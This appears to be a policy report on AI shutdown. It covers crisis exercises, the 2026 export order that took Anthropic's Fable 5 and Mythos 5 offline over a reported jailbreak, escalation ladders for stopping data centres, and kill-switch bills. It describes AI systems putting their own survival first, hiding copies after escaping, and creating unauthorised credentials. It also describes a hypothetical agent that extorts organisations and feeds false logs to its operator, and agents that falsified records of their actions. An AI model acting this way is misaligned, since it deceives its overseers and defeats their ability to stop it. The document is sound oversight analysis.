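The 26 deaths in the RAND scenario left no doubt that there was an emergency, but officials in European exercises had more trouble deciding whether they faced one. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

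Attribution was not among the six issues that dominated these sessions, presumably because the scenario named the model and said criminals were using it. The decision to act against the developer was harder because the government had publicly backed and funded the company, so acting meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Officials also had no independent way to assess the model's risks and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. As in the RAND exercise, they wanted technical expertise and channels to other countries in place beforehand, and found international negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun.

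In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build very powerful AI, players have to decide, before anything has gone wrong, whether to stop. Four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, choose their actions in secret and learn the results together. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports the lessons three senior facilitators drew from 43 games. In almost all of them, when a team was about to deploy the most powerful kind of system, the facilitator explicitly offered it a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks.

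In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but defections were common. Teams often discovered a rival's secret research by hacking, and in quite a few games the side that was behind then attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Better detection in these games could therefore lead to sabotage instead of a joint halt.

RAND's players were much more eager to shut systems down, but they were responding to an attack that had already killed people, and they had no company profits at stake. *Intelligence Rising* also encourages racing to some extent, since teams have win conditions and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as implicitly zero-sum. They designed it mainly for teaching, so its results are better evidence of how competition can override stated concerns than of how often real companies would refuse to stop.

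Another set of exercises is based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems improve themselves and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one with about a dozen players and half-hour rounds that each represented a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

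A participant in another of these exercises, held in Washington, described the outcome in a forum post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The AI openly went rogue, which gave the players an unmistakable warning, and governments shut it down internationally. But the shutdown took a few months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that they had lost.

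Attribution, which RAND's players wanted most, would not have saved the people in this game, because they had already recognised the threat, knew what was behind it and agreed to stop it. They needed to act faster and to find the remaining copies. This is one participant's account of one game, and the players reached their verdict by discussing what a superintelligent AI could probably do. The result also depends on the forecast's assumption that AI improves very quickly, because a delay of a few months does less damage if the escaped system is not much more capable than the one that gave the warning.

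## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

RAND's players doubted that the US government could shut down dangerous machines at short notice. On 12 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline within hours. Anthropic had released them only three days earlier. Officials were worried that people would use the models for hacking. Neither model had escaped or attacked anyone.

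According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the dispute, both products run on the same model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Jailbreaking Fable 5, or getting around its safeguards, might therefore give a user abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

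### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

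| Date and US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy calls Bessent |
| 12 June, 1:15 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
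| 26 June | The department allows selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The time of the phone call comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The times of the two notices come from copies kept by the outage tracker IsDown, in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic's notice appeared about three and a half hours after the letter arrived and about seven and a half hours after the phone call. These are announcement times, so the last customers may have lost access somewhat later, especially those who used the models through another company's cloud.

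### How an export licence became an off switch

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", including one inside the United States. He did not order a shutdown. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

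Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But the letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. If it had already known which customers were American, it could have kept serving them.

Officials probably wanted a complete shutdown, since they had asked for one over the phone that afternoon. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that cutting off all users may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, but Anthropic faced criminal penalties and could not tell its users apart, so it had few other options that evening.

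The legal term for those barred, "foreign person", excludes lawful residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) uses the broader term "foreign national", and some early reports counted people with green cards among those barred. The restriction did cover some of Anthropic's own employees, perhaps including researchers who could have fixed the problem.

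The department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence and takes effect without public rulemaking. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. That regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the letter applied to foreign persons everywhere.

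It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user abroad sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

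The government could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judges the government's authority at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole, not just those answers.

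On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, and a week later the department withdrew the controls. Anthropic had complied without waiting for a court to settle the legal question. A company that kept its models running while it went to court would have run a serious legal risk, but the shutdown would have taken much longer than one evening.

### Was the danger real?

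David Sacks, who had recently left as White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a serious jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort.

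A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this and said Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Another source told Nolan that nobody had mentioned a national security threat to the company before giving it the 90-minute deadline. But both sides' accounts imply that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models and that it did not do so until the letter arrived. The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic's hesitation was reasonable given the time and evidence it had.

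The technical evidence favours Anthropic. When the company repeated Amazon's tests, it found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but several US officials separately told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading and that GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen the research, said the finding was not a jailbreak.

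The government had also tested Fable 5 before its release. The Commerce Department's review found no significant concerns, according to the New York Times report, and Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such evaluations are done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the department. Yet according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

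A better argument for the order is that a more serious jailbreak could have given the public a hacking tool that no rival offers. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none was as capable as Mythos. On this view, a small gap in Fable's safeguards deserves more attention than the same gap in a weaker model. This explains why officials might treat Anthropic differently even though GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report. It doesn't explain the urgency as well, because nobody had yet found a broad jailbreak, though Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that someone probably would eventually.

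Officials may have had other evidence. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, though Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the order. But about two weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier version of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat.

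Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for acting on uncertain evidence. If officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and resolve the technical questions later. This rule is sensible when delay could do irreversible harm and a mistake is easy to undo. But it also requires someone to resolve those questions quickly, and in this case customers waited more than two weeks.

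A political dispute made the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In February President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The day after the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. That may be true, but the letter gave no reasons that would let outsiders check.

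### How access returned, and what customers lost

The department lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about eighteen and a half days offline.

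In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this lasting inconvenience to its users to close a gap it considered minor. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model performed worse than before.

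Many customers could switch to another model, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other products. The software company Notion moved its affected AI agents to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded an outage of 18 days and 19 hours, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Subscribers lost ten of the fourteen days in which their paid plans were meant to include Fable 5. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that the plans included the model only until 22 June, after which using it would cost extra. Anthropic later let subscribers use the model for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July.

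Security teams had more to lose because they were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers acquired similar tools. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred executives told the government that its order had taken the best models away from defenders. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired as a result, or whether attackers exploited any.

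The financial effect on Anthropic is also uncertain. The forecasting company FutureSearch modelled Anthropic's value 90 days after its planned stock market listing. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the suspension and rose towards $720 billion afterwards, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. This one model suggests that the order mainly worsened the pessimistic case. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that similar government action could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

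### One company out of several

If the ability described in Amazon's report was too dangerous for the public, the order did little about it, because anyone could still get the same help from GPT-5.5. As in the example of five developers, halting one company removes only the risk that company adds. To make the ability hard to obtain, officials would have needed to send similar letters to several developers, including foreign ones they had no authority over. If the danger lay in Mythos's greater abilities, restricting one company made more sense, but only until a rival's model matched them.

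The government soon extended a milder form of control to OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of its next models, the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing the government's order take Anthropic's models offline. On 26 June it introduced the new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to let the government examine new models before release, but had not made this compulsory.

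A congressman later asked Kessler how the government would get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. The June order therefore probably made developers more willing, in the short term, to do as officials asked. But OpenAI warned that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable, according to Axios.

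### How a disputed order affects the next one

A company can obey a formal order while telling the government as little as possible. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would want to work with the government if it thought official testing was inaccurate and could still lead to such drastic action. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Officials need that openness to learn of dangers only the developer can see, such as the messages between OpenAI's agents in May.

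The order could also change how outsiders report problems. In its critique *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim. A careful researcher may hesitate to report a minor flaw if doing so could take a product off the market for weeks, while a competitor might be tempted to exaggerate one.

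Invented numbers can illustrate how much this loss of trust could matter. Suppose a halt costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the danger is real. Ordering it is worthwhile if the danger is more than 1% likely, so the policy can pay off even if most orders are mistaken. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of another emergency of the same size, and a mistaken order reduces the chance of a prompt response to it from 95% to 85%. This adds 10% × 10% × $100 billion, or $1 billion, to the cost of the mistake, so the danger must be about 2% likely to justify the order.

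Even the higher threshold is low, so fear of a mistake is a poor reason to rule out ordering a halt. But in this example the loss of trust does as much harm as the shutdown itself, and officials could avoid some of that loss with little effort. They could show the developer the evidence when they issue the order, have someone independent review it within days, and state what would end the restrictions. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the criteria for restoring access and the technical evaluations behind the order. The Office of Representative Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

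Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Amodei had called for such a power days before the order. He wanted it to be based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. Members of Congress have since proposed laws for this purpose. After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, since other models could do the same things. A shared scale would have given the two sides something more specific to discuss during the 90 minutes, though officials would still need a way to check a developer's scores.

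After the order, French politicians from several parties said that a country relying on technology controlled by others risks being cut off, and a British member of parliament said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the episode angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. If foreign customers switch to non-American services or run open-weight models themselves, a future US order will stop fewer of the systems in use.

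### Why this was an easy shutdown

On 12 June, Anthropic had to stop answering its customers' requests. It knew where its service was running, and its cloud partners did as it asked. The models did not try to keep running, and nobody had to search for copies on other people's computers. By contrast, OpenAI needed ten days in July to stop every known copy of the research model family behind its rogue agents.

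The shutdown was also incomplete, since Anthropic kept the weights and must have continued running Fable 5 internally to test the new classifier. This was reasonable because the concern was what outsiders might do with the model. A similar order would have done little against OpenAI's research model in July, because that model had no customers to cut off and the agents running on it were already inside the company.

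## Legal powers and electrical power: stopping a data centre in the United States

When the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic in June 2026, the company switched off its own models. If a company could not or would not do that, the government would need another way to stop the computers, and people often suggest cutting their electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough.

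The analysis covers data centres in the United States that run advanced models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a dangerous system could run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those where a company could have built it.

The analysis also assumes that the system cannot quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up on other computers before people detect it and issue an order. They set aside the most extreme emergencies too, because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard the legal obstacles. The analysis therefore covers moderately dangerous systems running on hardware that someone can identify. Fewer incidents will fit that description as models get better at copying themselves.

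### Six rungs of escalation

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
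| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has logins or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to cut its network connections | Companies that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Officials must reach many private companies under untested or unsuitable laws, and may miss a connection |
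| 6 | Cut the facility off from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The fifth rung is harder than it looks because officials have to close every connection. Suppose a data centre has eight, and officials have an independent 95% chance of closing each one in time. Their chance of closing all eight is only 66%.

Officials would consider cutting the power only after the earlier steps had failed. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to act. The system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. People might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these four failures are not independent, since a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving or threatening the people in charge.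 If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, all four would occur together in only one case in 10,000.

That argument applies most clearly to a very capable adversary, whereas the white paper is mainly about a moderately capable one. But even a moderately capable agent could do some of this. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in used login details their operators did not know they had, and some falsified records of their own actions.

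### An agent on leased computers

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which the developer cannot help. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation centre, a building where several companies keep their computers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

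Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

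The first three rungs have now failed. The firm cannot trust its monitoring, cancelling the known credentials would leave others active, and the developer cannot reach the copy. The next party able to act is the operator of the building. The work itself might be easy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says of a local cutoff that "you literally unplug a cable", as Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

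But the operator would first have to believe the victims, even though its own customer's records looked clean. It might also worry about breaking its contract with the firm or disrupting other customers in the building. A court order would settle the worry about the contract, and a clear request from a government agency might be enough for an operator that already wanted to help.

The example depends on the firm being slow to act. Once hospitals start calling, a firm that did not want its agent to attack them could switch off its own leased machines without help from the developer or the utility. The danger lasts as long as the firm believes the false logs or prefers to keep the money. Even a willing company can lose hours, as OpenAI did on 19 July.

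### Why the computers may keep running

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the computers running the agent may be hard to find, the site may have backup power, or it may be unclear which laws and institutions apply.

The rules for the American grid do not anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) adds that they were not written for a world in which a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually obtain a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself to another facility. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that if private companies will not act voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown, with the grid as a weak fallback.

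Even if the law were clear, backup power would make it harder to stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on power produced on site. Data centres are built to survive a blackout, so the government can achieve less by causing one if the operator is well prepared.

Two federal measures in 2026 relied on backup power. During a heatwave in July, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could draw more power from the grid (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, a federal emergency order allowed a distributor to move customers with very large power needs onto backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).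 The government can evidently act on a data centre's grid connection when electricity is short. But these measures were meant to free up electricity for others, and the data centres could keep computing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials need 24 hours to get a court order and the utility needs another four to carry it out. If the data centre has enough fuel to run its generators for 48 hours, its computers stop 76 hours after officials went to court. An operator who agreed to help could stop them within minutes. Officials could shorten the wait by blocking fuel deliveries or ordering the operator to turn off the generators, but such an order would again depend on the operator.

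The white paper's conclusion is about what officials could lawfully do, which may differ from what they would do. In June Anthropic complied with an order of doubtful legality without waiting for a court to rule. A utility might do the same if a senior official called and said that people were dying. It might also refuse, because disconnecting the wrong customer could kill people too, and its lawyers would have no statute to cite. A government that relies on such a call will not know until the emergency whether the utility will agree.

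### Matching an order to an incident

Electricity is only one of the levels at which someone can stop an AI system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes levels from hardware and buildings, through communications networks, to software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out an order. This may not be the company that developed or owns the technology.

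An action at any level can be narrow or broad. On a network, someone might block a single internet address or cut the connections between many addresses. In a data centre, someone might disconnect one chip or the entire site. Broader actions usually disrupt more people who have nothing to do with the incident.

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block that person's internet address or restrict their access to the model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, different organisations may have to coordinate several broader measures to stop it.

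Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever issues an order may need to know where the incident is coming from, what action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls the means of taking that action, how officials can contact them, and how to check that it worked.

In June the Commerce Department knew whom to contact, but its legal tool could not separate the worrying requests from ordinary ones. In July Hugging Face could not have said whom to contact about OpenAI's agents, so even an official with unlimited legal power would not have known where to send an order.

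Depending on the answers to these questions, officials may also have reason to depart from the ladder's order. In the example of the leased computers, they could contact the building's operator without first trying the developer. The operator could disconnect the firm's machines without affecting other customers, which would be faster and less disruptive than going to court over the grid. For such cases, an up-to-date list of people at data centres who answer the phone at night could be more useful than a new legal power over utilities.

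The switch could also be built into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message every minute to keep operating. If the authorities stopped sending the messages, the chips would stop even if backup generators kept the power on. Officials would still need to know which chips to stop. An attacker could also block the messages and shut down everyone's computers, including those of hospitals and banks.

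Companies are meanwhile building their own layered defences to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut off the resources they need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These defences work on the first three rungs. They are also the fastest, provided that the company notices the problem and wants to stop.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

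On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It is the most detailed federal proposal for stopping a system that is already running. Its main terms are as follows.

| | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|
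| Systems covered | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Trigger | The system interferes with a shutdown instruction; does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage; hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend |
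| Decision-maker | The Secretary of Homeland Security, consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Deadline for stopping | None stated; the company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
| Review | The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court |
| Penalty | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

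Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, and suspend particular accounts. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

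After an order, the company would preserve the model's weights and records, tell users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. Outside verification could have mattered in July, when OpenAI's own first check missed a running copy.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The criticism is only partly fair to this bill, which covers in some detail how to carry out and check a shutdown when the company controls the computers. But an emergency order could go only to a covered company, and the bill contains no instructions for data-centre operators, network companies or utilities, so it goes no further than the third rung.

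In the example of the leased computers, there might be nobody to receive the order. The medium-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from its agent. The building's operator neither runs the model nor offers it. The developer may be a covered company because of its other business, but it has no control over this copy. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could then extend them to smaller firms. It might also require developers to keep a remote off switch in the models they license, if it decided that a licensed copy still counts as the developer's technology.

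The bill might not have covered the July break-in either. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers companies that offer the technology to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was arguably no longer controlled once the agents got out. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company would have a good argument that the exception applied. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exception when a system affects anyone outside the test.

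The reporting deadline would not have helped because, like California's, it would have fallen on 4 August, six days after OpenAI stopped the last known checkpoint. The department could act earlier if it learned of an incident some other way. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion piece on Lieu's website, also supports a proposal under which companies would report incidents to a federal department within seven days, and the department would notify Congress of the most serious within 48 hours.

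Under the bill, the maximum penalty for ignoring an order is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. The department could impose the penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the company still refused to comply, the Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue in a federal district court. Colgan and colleagues also expect a contested shutdown to end up in court.

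### Other proposals in Congress and California

Other kill-switch proposals in Congress include Senate Bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean. Feldgoise and colleagues list both alongside Lieu's. Broader bills would regulate advanced AI in general and include a power to block dangerous models. The AI publication Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

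Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Power to stop or block a model | Who decides | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order to slow, suspend or shut down a system after an incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
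| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Block dangerous models | New Commerce Department regulator | Introduced in the House; revised since |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval before an advanced model's release | New Commerce Department regulator | Proposed in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | New Commerce Department regulator | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's bill | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Leaked draft; Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws |
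| California executive order | None yet; the state is considering a mandatory emergency shutoff | Undecided | Experts are advising on recommendations |

A power to block a model is most effective before release, while the developer still holds every copy. It would do little about the agent on leased computers, because the developer had already licensed the model and the firm had then changed it. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a danger before a model was released, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to begin.

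Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to stop first and let it go to court afterwards, while Anthropic's bill would require the government to persuade a judge before anything stops. Anthropic's bill protects companies better from a mistaken order, but it gives a dangerous system more time. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, so the delay would depend mostly on how quickly officials could assemble the evidence, which would have been the slow part in July.

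Anthropic's threshold is also high. An agent that extorts money from a few hundred organisations is doing serious harm, but a judge might not consider that an imminent catastrophe. Lieu's bill would clearly apply to the same conduct if a covered company ran the agent, because nobody intended the extortion.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order tells the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up its work on recent AI oversight laws (*Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'*, 2026), but it does not itself give anyone the power to shut down a model. Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

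Five days later Newsom named four experts to advise on the recommendations, among them Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that they are considering ideas including an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models and independent reviewers who would work inside AI companies. Newsom defended the order, saying that California was "not waiting around" while the president neglected his duty to protect Americans.

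Whether California can carry out these ideas depends partly on Congress. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that required audits and incident reports, with penalties of $1 million per violation. As introduced, the act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This could have blocked California's independent reviewers, though the barred duties did not include shutdown. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the act's two sponsors, published an outline that would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones.

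### Who could misuse a kill switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill is definite about who would use it, but leaves much more to the Secretary's judgement on the other two questions.

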